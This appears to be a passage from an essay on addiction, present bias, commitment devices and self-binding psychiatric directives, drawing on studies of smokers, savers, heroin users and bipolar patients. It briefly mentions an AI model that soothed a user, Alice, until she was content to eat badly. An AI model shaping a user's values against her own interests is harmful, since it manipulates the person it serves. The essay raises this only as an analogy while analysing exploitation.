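Gruber and Köszegi found that smokers cut down after their state enacted a tax rise but before it took effect. Rational addiction predicts this, but so does their own model, because people with present bias still give the future some weight. If smokers follow a consistent plan, a government has reason to tax cigarettes only for the harm smoking does to others, but if they are present-biased, the tax should also cover "internalities", the harm smokers do to themselves. Gruber and Köszegi estimated that internalities justified at least another dollar of tax a pack. In Sam's case, at a later cost of 11, a tax of 0.7 in each period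 would be enough to put him off, since starting would then score 4 − 0.7 − 0.6 × 5.7 = −0.12.

A tobacco company that sells present-biased people an early pleasure with a later harm is profiting from a weakness in their judgment. Whether it exploits them depends on whether the long-run criterion is the right standard, which is open to doubt. The evidence on prices can't settle this, because it fits both a model in which the company does wrong and one in which it doesn't.

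### Cues that trigger use

Sam may plan sensibly on most days and smoke by mistake on others. Bernheim and Rangel (2004) model addiction this way in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*. They assume that addicts' use is often a mistake, that past use sensitises people to cues that trigger such mistakes, and that addicts know this about themselves and try to manage it.

The person in their model is always in one of two modes. In the cold mode they choose what they most prefer, which may include using the drug. In the hot mode they use it regardless of what they prefer. The chance of entering the hot mode depends on their history of use, the cues they encounter and the way of life they have chosen. Someone who foresees the danger can stay at home instead of going to a bar, or enter a residential clinic where they can't use at all.

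Suppose Sam now wants to quit smoking, and a relapse is worth −10 to him. An evening with friends who smoke is worth 3 and carries a 50% chance of relapse, so it scores 3 − 0.5 × 10 = −2. An evening at home is worth 0 and carries a 10% chance, so it scores −1, and he stays in. Then a tobacco company's adverts start to reach him at home and raise the risk there to 40%. Home now scores −4, so he goes out. He still wants to quit, but home is no longer much safer than going out, and someone watching might wrongly conclude that he has stopped caring about quitting.

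On this account, the adverts exploit Sam even though they tell him nothing false and don't change his preferences. But this result is clear partly because the model assumes that people in the hot mode use the drug regardless of what they prefer, which means their behaviour contains no verdict for a judge to weigh.

Bernheim and Rangel defend the assumption with neuroscience. In experiments, often on monkeys, the dopamine system at first responded to a reward's arrival, but with experience it responded instead to the cue that came before, and more strongly for larger rewards. They interpret this response as a fast, unreasoned forecast of pleasure. Addictive drugs act on the system directly, so the forecast it learns far exceeds the pleasure that follows. If that is right, a choice triggered by a cue can rest on a factual error, and a judge can disregard that choice without deciding what Sam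 ought to value.

A cigarette smoked on cue isn't necessarily a mistake. After slower reasoning, a person can reject the forecast or accept it, and even severely addicted people sometimes resist a craving. A judge therefore needs evidence that the cue distorted this person's choice on this occasion.

The cue model also leads to different advice about taxes. Since a person in the hot mode uses the drug whatever it costs, a higher price may leave him just as addicted and poorer. Bernheim and Rangel argue that taxes on addictive goods can therefore be counterproductive, even when people consume too much. They put more weight on limiting adverts and helping people control themselves.

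### What a dose is worth while craving

Bernheim and Rangel assume that addicts understand their own susceptibility, which is questionable. Loewenstein holds that they don't, and that addiction depends on this lack of understanding. Badger and colleagues (2007) tested how well 13 heroin addicts who had switched from heroin to buprenorphine, a substitute, could allow for a change of state.

*Addicts underestimate the power of their own craving* (Jarrett, 2007) describes a study in which participants spent eight weeks making real choices between cash and an extra dose of buprenorphine to take five days later, when their next regular dose would be overdue. They chose either just before a regular dose, while they were craving, or just after it, when they were satiated. The median value of the extra dose was $60 while craving and $35 when satiated, although it would arrive at the same time and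 meet the same need. While craving, they valued an immediate extra dose at $75. The five-day wait therefore lowered its value by $15, and satiation lowered it by a further $25.

Like the calm smokers who misjudged their own craving, these participants already knew craving well. Their error suggests that even people who manage their cravings skilfully may prepare for weaker cravings than they will have.

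A sample of thirteen people is too small for a precise estimate, and those thirteen may not have been typical. *Deprivation Has Inconsistent Effects on Delay Discounting* reports that in a closely related eight-week buprenorphine study by Giordano, Bickel and colleagues, another thirteen people started but dropped out. They either failed to provide clean urine samples or didn't come back. If Badger and colleagues lost people in the same way, their figures describe those who were best at staying off heroin.

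The satiated participants had also just taken an opioid, so they were comfortable but not drug-free when they valued the dose at $35. The $60 may have been the better forecast of what the dose would be worth to them when it was overdue. An accurate forecast wouldn't settle whether they were right to want the dose that much, though buprenorphine does relieve real distress.

### Wanting more without liking more

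The neuroscientists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge explain addiction by separating wanting, the drive to seek something, from liking, the pleasure it gives. They call their theory incentive sensitisation, and its steps are:

1. Repeated use makes the brain's dopamine system respond more strongly to the drug and to cues associated with it.
2. This system produces wanting, and different brain processes produce liking.
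3. The processes that produce liking don't become more sensitive, and tolerance may reduce the pleasure.
4. So wanting can grow while liking stays the same or shrinks.

Experiments on rats provide the best evidence. Rats make recognisable facial expressions when they taste something sweet, and researchers use these to measure liking. In the experiments that Bernheim and Rangel review, amphetamine injected into part of the dopamine system made rats want a reward more without making them like it more. Rats with massive damage to the system still showed normal signs of liking.

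The theory also changes the interpretation of an experiment by James Olds and Peter Milner, in which rats pressed a lever thousands of times an hour to stimulate their own brains. Loewenstein inferred from the pressing that the stimulation was intensely pleasurable. If wanting and liking are separate, the pressing shows only that the rats wanted more stimulation.

The evidence from humans is mixed. Bernheim and Rangel cite studies in which drugs that block dopamine did not change how much pleasure people got from amphetamine or nicotine. Korb and colleagues (2020) gave 131 healthy volunteers a dopamine blocker, an opioid blocker or a placebo. Both blockers reduced the effort people made to get food, but only the opioid blocker reduced their positive facial reactions to rewards they liked. These results fit the theory, but neither drug changed how much people said they wanted or liked the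 rewards.

A result from Ferreri and colleagues (2019) fits it poorly. In separate sessions, they gave 27 people a drug that raises dopamine, a drug that blocks it and a placebo, and had them listen to music. Raising dopamine increased both their pleasure and their motivation to hear more, while blocking it reduced both. Pleasure in music may depend on anticipation more than pleasure in sugar does, so both results could be right. Neither experiment involved addicted people.

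*A neuroeconomic signature of opioid craving* studied addiction in 35 people on methadone treatment. When participants craved opioids more, they would pay more for goods and foods they associated with their drug use, but not for other things they found equally desirable. This is good evidence that craving directs wanting at particular objects. But willingness to pay measures wanting, so it can't establish that their liking stayed the same. The separation of wanting from liking is well supported in rats and plausible in people, but it is not yet an established explanation of human addiction.

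If the theory is right, a supplier can't defend itself by pointing out that customers keep coming back, since they might do so just as often if the product had stopped pleasing them. A critic still needs to show that customers don't endorse coming back, because people can want things for reasons other than pleasure. For example, a mountaineer may hate most of a climb and be glad to have done it.

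### Signs that help to sort cases

A judge who has only one person's history can look for signs that the person's cravings are passing states they disapprove of when calm, or signs that their calm values have changed.

| Sign | Suggests passing states | Suggests a lasting change of values |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to quit | Repeated attempts, with relapses on cue | No attempts, and no wish to make one |
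| Pleasure | Use continues as pleasure falls | The person still values what the use brings |
| Prices and cues | Cues set off use that the person had not planned | Use follows plans and prices, with or without cues |
| Verdict after long abstinence | Glad to have stopped | Still thinks the use was worth it |

Attempts to quit are the easiest sign to observe, and they count for more when someone gives something up for them, as smokers do when they sign contracts that fine them for relapsing. But some drug users enter detox because a break will make the next high stronger, and a person who never tries to quit may want to but have lost hope. Failing to quit is also weak evidence that someone wasn't sincere. Among American smokers, education made little difference to how many wanted to quit or tried to, but the more educated were far more likely to succeed.

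Falling pleasure does not by itself show that an addict is making a mistake. At fifty, Sam scores −2 if he smokes and −8 if he stops, so he has reason to continue even if smoking no longer brings him any positive pleasure. Becker and Murphy's consistent planner would also continue. It helps to ask what the person expects from the next dose. Someone who expects only relief and gets it may not be making an error, but someone who keeps expecting a pleasure that never comes is making one. *Addiction and Cue-Conditioned Cognitive Processes* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2002) quotes a review in which addicts describe trying to recover highs they remember, often without success.

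Sensitivity to price isn't a reliable sign of control. Chaloupka (1990), in *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking*, found that more addicted smokers responded more to price changes in the long run than less addicted ones. Responses to cues are more informative. American soldiers addicted to heroin or opium in Vietnam relapsed much less after coming home than other young male addicts did, plausibly because they had left the cues behind. But they had also left a war, and may have had fewer other troubles than the men they were compared with. Responding to a cue also isn't in itself a sign of addiction, since the smell of a barbecue makes most people want to eat.

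A reminder offers a more direct test. Bernheim and Rangel report that addicts are less likely to use, at least for a while, if someone reminds them during a craving of bad consequences they already know about. If such a reminder changes the choice, the craving had probably made the person lose sight of something they care about. The reminder might also work by making them feel ashamed, so asking why they changed their mind can help distinguish the two explanations.

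The verdict after long abstinence seems the best of the four, because withdrawal is over and cravings are rarer. Its main weakness is that people who recover are a selected group. Those who valued the drug most may still be taking it, and some who regretted it most may have died. Suppose 20 of 100 users recover and 18 of those 20 regret having used, while only 40 of the other 80 would say the same. A researcher who interviews only the recovered users will find that 90% regret it, although the figure for all 100 is 58%.

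People also change for other reasons during a long abstinence. *Cue-Triggered Addiction and Natural Recovery* extends Bernheim and Rangel's model to people who recover without treatment, partly by assuming that drug use becomes less rewarding with age. A man of fifty who disapproves of his drug use at twenty-five may be judging it by his current tastes. He may also have forgotten how strong the craving was, and so blame himself for what the dealer did. A support group may have both helped him understand his past and taught him what to say about it.

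### When the person calmly approves

Some people always approve of their addiction. Coffee drinkers regularly take an addictive drug and rarely seek treatment to control their use. Frankfurt's willing addict has the same attitude to a more dangerous drug. If such a person has thought about how the habit formed and still endorses it, the supplier has not exploited them.

An addict who says "I enjoy it" doesn't necessarily approve of his addiction. A smoker who has failed to quit six times may call himself a happy smoker because it is less painful than calling himself a failure. One can ask how he would react if he woke up tomorrow with no craving and no withdrawal. The willing addict would try to get the craving back, and many coffee drinkers might. If the smoker would be relieved, he has put up with his addiction rather than approved of it.

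Approval that the drug itself helped to produce is harder to interpret. Loewenstein cites a description of addicts who gradually give up whatever interferes with their drug use or doesn't lead to it. After ten years of that, a person may sincerely rank the drug above everything else because little else is left. Similarly, Alice was satisfied with her AI assistant after it had soothed her until she was content to eat badly.

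Yet people often come to value things through long exposure to them, and we don't think worse of a music teacher whose pupils end up unable to imagine life without music. Becker and Murphy even count music among the things to which people can be addicted. So the judge should ask whether the person would accept how their values changed if they saw the change clearly, including what they lost. Someone who started at thirty knowing the risks and can still say what they gave up has a strong claim to be believed, much stronger than that of an equally content person who started at fifteen and can't remember enjoying anything else.

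A person's sincere and well-informed approval counts only for that person. Bernheim and Rangel cite an estimate that 15 to 16% of people who try cocaine become addicted within ten years, and a dealer can't tell beforehand which of them will be glad of it. An advert that reminds a contented smoker to buy another packet also reaches Sam, who is at home trying to quit.

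## Using a person's precommitments as evidence

Sam says he wants to quit smoking, but he may not mean it. His wish is easier to believe if he hands over his cigarette money for six months and agrees to lose it unless he quits. Economists often also conclude from choices like this that the person has revealed which of his conflicting verdicts should count.

1. Someone who expects her calm and hot verdicts to conflict can restrict her later choice or leave it open.
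2. Restricting it costs her money or freedom and brings her no other benefit.
3. So if she restricts it, she sides with the verdict that made the restriction.
4. Therefore a judge should use that verdict to decide whether an input exploited her.

Ericson and Laibson define a taste for commitment as a strict preference for having fewer options later, and they count only restrictions that people aim at themselves. A smoker who flushes her cigarettes down the toilet may have such a taste, but a general who burns the bridge behind her army need not, because her aim is to convince the enemy that the army will fight. Experiments can test the first three steps, but take-up figures can't establish the fourth, which is a claim about authority.

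### Locked savings

For *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Ashraf, Karlan and Yin worked with a rural bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao to design an account that stayed locked until a date or balance the client chose when opening it. The account paid 4% interest, the same as an ordinary account, so clients got no financial reward for accepting the lock. The bank allowed early withdrawals only for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area. Of the 710 clients offered the account, 202 (28.4%) opened one.

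The researchers compared the clients they had randomly assigned to the offer with a control group and with a group whom marketers visited at home and urged to save in ordinary accounts. After a year, average savings at the bank had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more in the offer group than in the control group. This difference was about 81% of what clients had held before, but the estimate was imprecise, and the difference in average savings growth between the offer and marketing groups could have been due to chance. There was clearer evidence that clients in the offer group were more likely to have increased their savings at all, by 10 percentage points compared with the control group and about 6 points compared with the marketing group.

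In a survey before the offer, clients chose between 200 pesos now and a larger sum in a month, and then between the same sums in six and seven months. Women who were more impatient in the first choice than in the second were about 16 percentage points more likely to open the locked account, as one would expect if they were protecting their plans from present bias. But the difference was only marginally significant, it was small and unreliable among men, and answers to similar questions about rice and ice cream did not predict who opened the account.

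The clients' behaviour when the locks expired is more direct evidence of which verdict they endorsed. Within the year, 110 accounts reached their chosen date, and in 109 the clients rolled their savings over instead of withdrawing them. Six more accounts reached their target balance, and all six clients moved the money into a new locked account, although some could have earned more interest elsewhere. These people had lived with the restriction and were free to drop it. However, half of all the accounts never held more than the opening deposit of 100 pesos, or about $2, and a person can leave $2 in a bank out of inertia.

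Some clients may also have wanted to protect the money from other people. A woman who locks up her savings so that her husband can't spend them hasn't sided with one of her own verdicts against another. Married women were no more likely than single women to open the account, which counts against husbands as the main reason. But Ashraf and colleagues point out that most single women in the Philippines live with extended families, who may also make demands on their money.

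### Smokers who risk their own money

Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, tested a contract with less room for such motives. Staff from the same bank approached smokers in the street and offered them a deposit account that paid no interest. Clients could pay in for six months but not withdraw. Then they took a urine test for nicotine and its by-product cotinine. If they passed, they got their money back, and if they failed or didn't turn up, the bank gave it all to charity.

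Only 11% of the smokers signed, but those who did deposited an average of 550 pesos, about a fifth of a month's income. The researchers gave surprise tests at twelve months, after the bank had settled all the accounts and nobody could gain money by cheating. Smokers who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, whose pass rate was between 8.9% and 14.7%. The ranges reflect different assumptions about people who refused the test or whom the researchers couldn't find.

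Yet 66% of the people who signed failed to quit and lost their deposits. At six months, the offer had raised the pass rate by about 3 percentage points among everyone who received it. If it affected only the 11% who signed, then roughly 27 of every 100 signers passed because of the contract (3 ÷ 0.11). Since 34 of every 100 passed, another 7 or so would have passed without it.

It is unclear whether those 66 really sided with their calm verdict. Their failure alone doesn't show that they were insincere, but Giné and colleagues found that the clients who failed had made fewer and smaller deposits after opening their accounts. Some may have changed their minds about quitting well before the test, while others may have seen that they were going to fail and deposited less to limit their loss.

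Most clients also received weekly visits from a collector, and some may have paid partly because the collector was at the door. J-PAL, a research network that summarised the trial, notes that nobody knows how much of the effect came from the money and how much from these visits. The researchers disclose that Karlan was president of stickK.com, a company that offers commitment contracts online, and that Zinman was one of its advisers.

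Another group of smokers in the trial received free cards with unpleasant pictures of what smoking does to the body. Over 99% accepted them, but a year later only about 5% said they still used them to manage cravings, and the cards had no effect on quitting. Accepting free help that doesn't restrict a person's choices is therefore very weak evidence of which verdict that person endorses.

### Paying for sobriety and choosing groceries in advance

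If a contract pays people to do something, they may take it for the money. A man who expects to be sober anyway will accept a bonus for sobriety. To learn whether he wants the pressure to stay sober, a researcher has to let him choose between the bonus and an unconditional payment at least as large as the most he could earn by staying sober.

Frank Schilbach's *Alcohol and Self-Control* (2019) followed 229 low-income cycle-rickshaw drivers in Chennai, India, who visited a study office for breath tests over three weeks. Paying some of them to arrive sober reduced their daytime drinking. When Schilbach let drivers choose between payments that required sobriety and payments that did not, over half were willing to give up money to have the requirement. Confusion or politeness is a less plausible explanation for a choice that loses people income, so this is some of the best evidence that people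 mean their precommitments.

Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger (2020), in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*, compared people who commit with people who don't. Their participants ordered groceries for home delivery and could change the order when the food arrived, which many did. When the researchers offered to make the advance order final, about half accepted, but those who accepted were less likely to have changed their earlier order. This is probably because people with the largest conflicts are often unaware of them. So judges will tend to find precommitments among people who need them less, and not among those whose verdicts conflict most.

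### Why people accept commitments they may not want

Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2021), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, tested the inference by offering gym members a choice between a sum of money with no conditions and a contract that paid the same sum only if they visited the gym at least a certain number of times. They also offered members a contract that paid only if they visited fewer times than that. A woman who sides with her plan to exercise has a reason to accept the contract for more visits, and the same reason should lead her to refuse the one for fewer. About half of the people who took the contract for more visits also took the one for fewer.

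People may accept a contract out of confusion, because they misread the terms or choose almost at random between options that seem about equally good. They may also want to please the experimenter, assuming that researchers wouldn't offer a contract they didn't approve of. In neither case does acceptance show which verdict a person endorses. Researchers can roughly measure the problem by also offering the opposite contract. Suppose 60 of 100 users accept a lock that closes an app early and 30 accept one that keeps them in it late. If confused and obliging people accept both locks equally often, as many as 30 of the 60 may have accepted the early lock out of confusion or a wish to please.

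Carrera and colleagues also made some members more aware of how far they tend to depart from their plans. This reduced demand for the contracts, though it should have increased demand if people commit because they foresee such a conflict. The better-informed members may have realised that they would probably miss the target and lose the money. Using a model with present bias, the researchers estimated that the contracts left members worse off overall, and that paying people for each visit would have produced the same change in exercise more efficiently.

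A third explanation, partial awareness, applies to people who understand the contract and sincerely want it to work. They know they will be tempted but underestimate how much. Suppose staying in the app gives Ruth a gain of 7 now and a loss of 8 tomorrow, and in the evening she will give tomorrow a weight of 0.6. She can set a penalty beforehand that she incurs immediately if she stays.

| Weight she expects to give tomorrow | How tempting she expects staying to be | Penalty she sets | What happens | Long-run value |
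|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, which is correct | 7 − 4.8 = +2.2 | 2.5 | She leaves | 0 |
| 0.8 | 7 − 6.4 = +0.6 | 1 | She stays and pays | 7 − 8 − 1 = −2 |
| 1 | 7 − 8 = −1 | None | She stays | 7 − 8 = −1 |

Ruth does worse if she is partly aware of her bias than if she is unaware of it, because her penalty is large enough to hurt her but too small to change her behavior.

In *When Commitment Fails*, Anett John (2020) describes an experiment with 913 people in the Philippines, some of whom were offered a savings account with regular instalments. The account let them choose their own savings plan and penalty for missing payments. The offer raised average savings considerably, but 55% of those who opened the account defaulted and lost money. People who seemed more aware of their present bias were less likely to sign up and less likely to default. John suggests that many clients knew enough about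 themselves to want a commitment, but not enough to choose a sufficiently strong one.

Innovations for Poverty Action's *When Commitment Fails*, a summary of the same experiment, reports that 27% of people took up the instalment account and 42% took up a different account that only restricted withdrawals. The second account was less demanding because clients didn't have to choose a penalty or keep to a schedule.

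If people defaulted because they were only partly aware of their self-control problems, they did endorse their calm verdict, so defaulting is poor evidence that they had secretly preferred to spend. The size of a penalty is also a poor measure of conviction. A client who cares a lot about saving may set a small penalty because she is optimistic about her self-control.

### A choice about choices

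Even if Ruth avoids all these problems, the final step of the inference doesn't follow. Suppose that at 18:00 she pays $5 for a lock that will close the companion app at 23:20. She understands the lock, she isn't trying to please anyone or protect her evenings from anyone else, and she correctly predicts how much she will want to stay.

The obstacle is the non-comparability problem. At 18:00 Ruth chooses between an evening with a lock and one without, and at 23:30 she chooses between company and sleep. The options and her state differ, so the earlier choice can't show that the later one is a mistake. The earlier choice is about which choices to face, and she made it while calm. Treating it as decisive assumes that calm choices have authority, which is what the judge was trying to find out.

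Ruth's willingness to pay doesn't make the argument less circular. She might pay $5 at 18:00 to install the lock and $8 at 23:30 to remove it. She could also bind herself in the other direction by buying a year's subscription that she can't cancel during a good conversation, knowing that she will want to cancel it at breakfast. Anyone who thinks a precommitment always identifies the right verdict has to side with lonely Ruth about the subscription and with calm Ruth about the lock.

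Asking a more general question raises the same problem. If the judge asks Ruth who should be in charge of locks, she will again be in a hot or cold state when she answers. Gary Watson made a similar objection to Frankfurt's second-order desires.

A precommitment is still better evidence than an ordinary calm verdict. Ruth's plan to stay for twenty minutes showed only that she had a bedtime in mind. If she buys the lock, she has foreseen the conflict, considered how she will feel at 23:20 and decided not to act on that feeling, which is close to reflective endorsement. If she chooses the lock both when she is lonely and when she is calm, the judge doesn't need to rank the two states.

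The lock can also serve as an instruction. If Ruth tells the app at 18:00 not to keep her past 23:20, she has made an arrangement about her own evening, and the app's designers have a reason to respect it even if staying would have been better for her. Ulysses gave his crew an instruction like this. Such instructions get their authority from the idea that people should be able to make arrangements that their later wishes can't undo, much as they can make promises. Many people accept that idea, but it is a value judgment that the lock does not prove. An instruction for Tuesday also doesn't establish what Ruth wanted on Wednesday, when she set no lock.

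### Elster's doubts about self-binding

The social theorist Jon Elster made Ulysses the standard example of self-binding in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), where he also suggested that a society can bind itself by adopting a constitution. He withdrew much of that comparison in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000). He argued that people who write constitutions often want to bind others, such as their political opponents or later generations. Even a society that wants to bind itself may be unable to, because it has no outside party to enforce the constraint, as Ulysses had in his crew. Elster had also noted that people tend to write constitutions during crises, when passions are strong, so the people writing them may not be the calm party.

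His doubts about societies suggest checks on individual cases. A Filipino saver who locks up money to keep it from her relatives is binding others. Enforcement can also be weak. Most clients in the locked-savings study bought a box that only the bank had a key to, but the box was easy to break open. Clients who had chosen a target balance could in principle have borrowed the missing amount for five minutes and withdrawn everything, though the researchers saw no sign that anyone did. If a person leaves herself an easy way out, the judge should ask whether she wanted a firm rule or a reminder.

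Elster's point about crises applies to people who make resolutions the morning after. Ruth is exhausted and ashamed at 08:00. If she buys a lock that shuts the app for a year, she precommits in a state that may be as hot as her loneliness was. The lock would be better evidence if she had set it on an ordinary afternoon.

### A protocol for asking

A researcher or a company could use these results to find out whether someone endorses a restriction. In Ruth's case, the procedure would go as follows.

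1. Offer her options that bind and options that don't. She can choose a lock that closes the app at 23:20, a reminder that she can dismiss, or neither. On a separate occasion, offer her a lock in the opposite direction, which fines her for leaving before 00:50.
2. Find out what each option is worth to her in real money, including how much she would pay to avoid it. The researcher can ask for the most she would pay and then draw a price at random. Ruth gets the lock at the drawn price if it is no higher than her limit, so she gains nothing by misstating it.
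3. Ask when she is lonely and again when she is calm. Each time, ask about tonight's lock and also about a lock for next Tuesday, so that her present state and the immediacy of the choice don't always change together.
4. Build in the same delay for setting and removing a lock. If either takes a day, Ruth can't impose a harsh rule in a moment of shame or cancel a sensible one in a moment of longing. Genuine emergencies need an exception, like the bank's exception for hospital bills.
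5. Ask again after she has spent some weeks with the lock and some without it. She should have to renew it actively, because a lock that renews itself would make inertia look like approval.
6. At every stage, ask her to explain the terms in her own words, to say whom the lock is meant to restrain, and to predict how often she will stay late. Compare the prediction with what she does.

The reminder makes the price of the lock easier to interpret. If Ruth would pay $1 for the reminder and $4 for the lock, the restriction itself is worth about $3 to her. If she would pay $1 for the reminder but would have to be paid $2 to accept the lock, she wants help remembering her plan but also wants to make the final decision herself.

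Real stakes matter because, as Bernheim and Taubinsky note, the choices people say they would make differ systematically from the ones they make. One possible reason is that people work out what they prefer only when they have to choose. But a choice about a lock can't reveal everything. Ericson and Laibson suggest also asking people what they would like to choose at a later date in a given state, on the understanding that the answer isn't binding. Ruth might answer that she'd like to leave at 23:20 unless she has had a terrible day, an exception that her choice about a simple lock wouldn't reveal.

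| What Ruth does | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Pays for the lock in both states and renews it after experience | She sides with leaving early, and the judge needn't rank her states |
| Pays for it when calm and pays to remove it when lonely | The conflict remains, and the price in each state doesn't settle it |
| When lonely, wants tonight's lock removed but pays to keep next Tuesday's | Immediacy explains the exception better than loneliness does |
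| Accepts the lock and its opposite | She is confused or obliging, so neither choice counts for much |
| Takes the reminder and refuses the lock | She wants to remember her plan without being bound by it |

When Ruth is lonely, she wants an exception to the lock for that evening but still wants to keep next Tuesday's, like a smoker who promises to quit after one last cigarette. She would make the same exception every evening, so the case for the long-run criterion is stronger than it would be if loneliness had changed her mind about the lock altogether.

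### When someone refuses to bind themselves

About 72% of the bank's clients turned down the locked account, and 89% of the smokers turned down the contract. Turning down the contract doesn't show that a smoker endorsed smoking, since most American smokers in 2000 said they wanted to quit.

People refuse to commit themselves for many reasons. Some don't foresee the conflict, and the grocery experiment suggests that this is common among those whose choices shift most. Others foresee it but expect to manage without help, or worry that they will need their money or their phone in an emergency. A person who knows herself very well may refuse because no penalty she can afford would make her keep the commitment. Ericson and Laibson also stress that a person can favour the present without wanting commitment. They list as an open question why markets offer so few pure commitments and why people will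 usually pay so little for them, even in laboratory experiments designed to detect demand.

A refusal is more informative if these explanations don't apply. Suppose Ruth has stayed up late many times and accurately predicts how often she will do it again. She is offered a free, effective lock with an emergency exit, and she turns it down both when she is calm and when she is lonely. She probably does want to decide each evening as it comes, and a judge would have little evidence for overruling her 23:30 verdict on the grounds that she had "really" wanted a lock. But she would only have agreed to leave the decision to her later self, and she could still object to how the app influenced it.

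## Self-binding directives in psychiatry

If Ruth sets a lock on her companion app, her phone enforces it, and a mistake leads to little more than a dull evening. Someone who expects a future mental illness to make her refuse treatment needs other people to enforce her decision, perhaps by taking her to hospital and giving her drugs while she objects. A precommitment that asks others to override one's later wishes is called a Ulysses contract or, in psychiatry, a self-binding directive. The doctors who act on one have to choose between the verdict the patient wrote earlier and the conflicting one she gives them now.

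Most of the research concerns bipolar disorder, in which episodes of mania or depression alternate with periods of health. Mania typically brings relentless energy, elation and a loss of inhibition, sometimes with delusions. It produces the same kind of conflict as a hot state like hunger, although it can last for months and pull a person towards many things at once. *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* (Gergel and Owen, 2015) describes P, a 48-year-old former electrician who has been in hospital about twenty times. During one episode he lost everything in his flat, including the bed. When he is manic he resists treatment and seems to be in control, so doctors usually wait until he has done himself serious damage. When he is well, he asks them to detain him as soon as an episode begins, although he hates being detained.

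Gergel and Owen think savings accounts with penalties are a misleading comparison for cases like P's. A tempted saver still remembers why she wanted to save, but when P is manic, he no longer has his usual priorities to hold him back.

### From drafting to revocation

The Netherlands has had a law on these directives since 2008. The original statute, published in the Dutch official gazette, Staatsblad (2006), was meant to let hospitals admit and treat people who were not willing when the time came, if they had agreed earlier, while competent. Gergel and Owen report that patients' organisations had campaigned for the law because they wanted access to compulsory treatment before the risk became immediate. A new act replaced it in 2020, and the government later published a draft revision on its consultation website, Internetconsultatie.nl.

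The drafting rules apply to anyone aged sixteen or over who can reasonably judge their own interests in psychiatric care. The patient and the clinician in charge of her care write down the circumstances in which she must receive compulsory care to prevent serious harm, what that care may include, how long it may last and when it must stop. They also set an expiry date for the directive. An independent doctor or other approved expert states whether she is capable of making these decisions. She, the clinician and the hospital's medical director sign the directive.

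Naming the signs of an episode is hard. P lists fast speech, irritability, preaching from the Bible, travelling and discussing philosophical questions. Gergel and Owen also describe a directive under the earlier Dutch law that authorised six weeks of compulsory treatment if a woman showed at least two of eight signs, including buying presents and inviting people to dinner.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the eight signs has a 5% chance of appearing in a healthy week, independently of the others. The chance of at least two is 1 − 0.95⁸ − 8 × 0.05 × 0.95⁷, or about 5.7%, so the woman would meet the test about three times a year while well. Requiring three signs would cut this to about once every three years, but doctors would be slower to catch a real episode.

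Some signs of lost capacity are also circular. Gergel (2022), in *Advance directives for mental illness raise deep ethical questions*, suggests that a person's own indicators could include a sudden reluctance to take their usual treatment. The Dutch woman's list included a "basic rejecting attitude". If refusing treatment is evidence that the refusal is invalid, a patient who has changed her mind for good reasons will struggle to prove it. Refusal should therefore count as evidence of lost capacity only alongside signs that don't depend on whether the patient agrees with her doctors.

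Under the draft revision, a clinician who sees the circumstances described in the directive must also find that the patient meets the general criteria for compulsory care. Her disorder must be causing serious harm or a considerable risk of it, and there must be no voluntary or milder option. The care must also be proportionate and likely to work. A psychiatrist reports on her health, the harm and whether the circumstances match the directive. The public prosecutor decides whether to apply to a judge for a ruling. Once the prosecutor has applied, the clinician may start temporary compulsory care before the judge rules, but must give written reasons, and the patient can complain.

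These general criteria also apply to patients without directives, so the draft doesn't clearly give patients' organisations the lower threshold they originally wanted. A directive could still lead to earlier treatment by showing the psychiatrist how serious harm begins in that patient.

The patient may change or withdraw her directive, but the rules for drafting it apply again. That seems to mean an expert must find her capable before she can withdraw it, so she can't cancel it just by objecting during an episode. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a German study from 2022, treats it as a defining feature of these directives that people can't revoke them in the circumstances for which they wrote them.

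Few Dutch patients receive compulsory care on the basis of a self-binding directive. Dwangindezorg.nl's *Ketenmonitor Wvggz* (2024) reports about three court authorisations a month based on a directive in 2023, up from two in 2022. That is roughly 36 for the year, or about 0.2% of the 15,655 care authorisations judges issued. The count excludes people who wrote a directive and then accepted treatment voluntarily, perhaps because the directive reminded them of what they had agreed. Complexity may be one reason there are so few authorisations. In the explanatory memorandum to the draft, Internetconsultatie.nl's *Memorie van toelichting Evaluatiewet Wvggz en Wzd*, the government reports that practitioners find the act's procedures in general too extensive and hard to carry out.

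### A directive in use

In *Ulysses looks back* (2026), Stephenson, Scholten and colleagues published what they believe is the first case report of someone using a self-binding directive. "Jessica", a woman in her fifties with bipolar disorder, took part in a project in South East London. English law doesn't formally support self-binding, so her directive was a request that doctors could consider but didn't have to follow.

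At the first drafting meeting with her psychiatrist, Jessica had the basic capacity to decide. But she was depressed and found it hard to imagine recovering, so the team postponed the meeting until she was better. She finished the document in August 2021, and her view of it then changed as she became ill and recovered.

| Jessica's state | Her view of the directive |
|---|---|
| Well, just after drafting it | Professionals should follow what she wrote when well |
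| Early signs of relapse | She endorses it and is willing to plan her care with staff |
| Manic | They should disregard it, because she wrote it while depressed |
| Recovered, almost a year after her detention | They were right to follow it, though she wants some changes |

The objection she made while manic was partly true, because depression had interrupted the drafting. But the doctors could check it, because the document recorded that her depression had lifted and included a psychiatrist's assessment of her capacity at the time. It also contained her description of how she behaves when manic. The doctors detained her under the Mental Health Act.

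When manic, Jessica cares more about avoiding weight gain than about calming the mania, and she stops taking olanzapine, which makes her put on weight. Her directive therefore warned against olanzapine and proposed drugs she was more likely to accept. By writing her expected objection into the plan, she found a treatment that came closer to satisfying both what she wants when manic and what she wants when well.

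At least thirteen professionals dealt with Jessica during the crisis, but only two used her document to plan her treatment, and both had worked in a team connected with the project. Writing a document in the project took an average of 38 minutes with a facilitator and 78 minutes with a clinician, which achieves little if most staff never read it.

The researchers chose Jessica because her case clearly captured the experience of self-binding, and she was keen to publicise it. Nobody can tell from one case how often directives work, or what would have happened to her without one. Other recent studies mostly collect opinions. In two 2023 papers titled *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues interviewed Dutch patients and professionals with experience of legally enforceable directives, and Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues compared research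 involving stakeholders in three countries. Interviews can reveal problems, but measuring whether directives shorten episodes or prevent harm would require comparing similar patients with and without them.

### What people with bipolar disorder say

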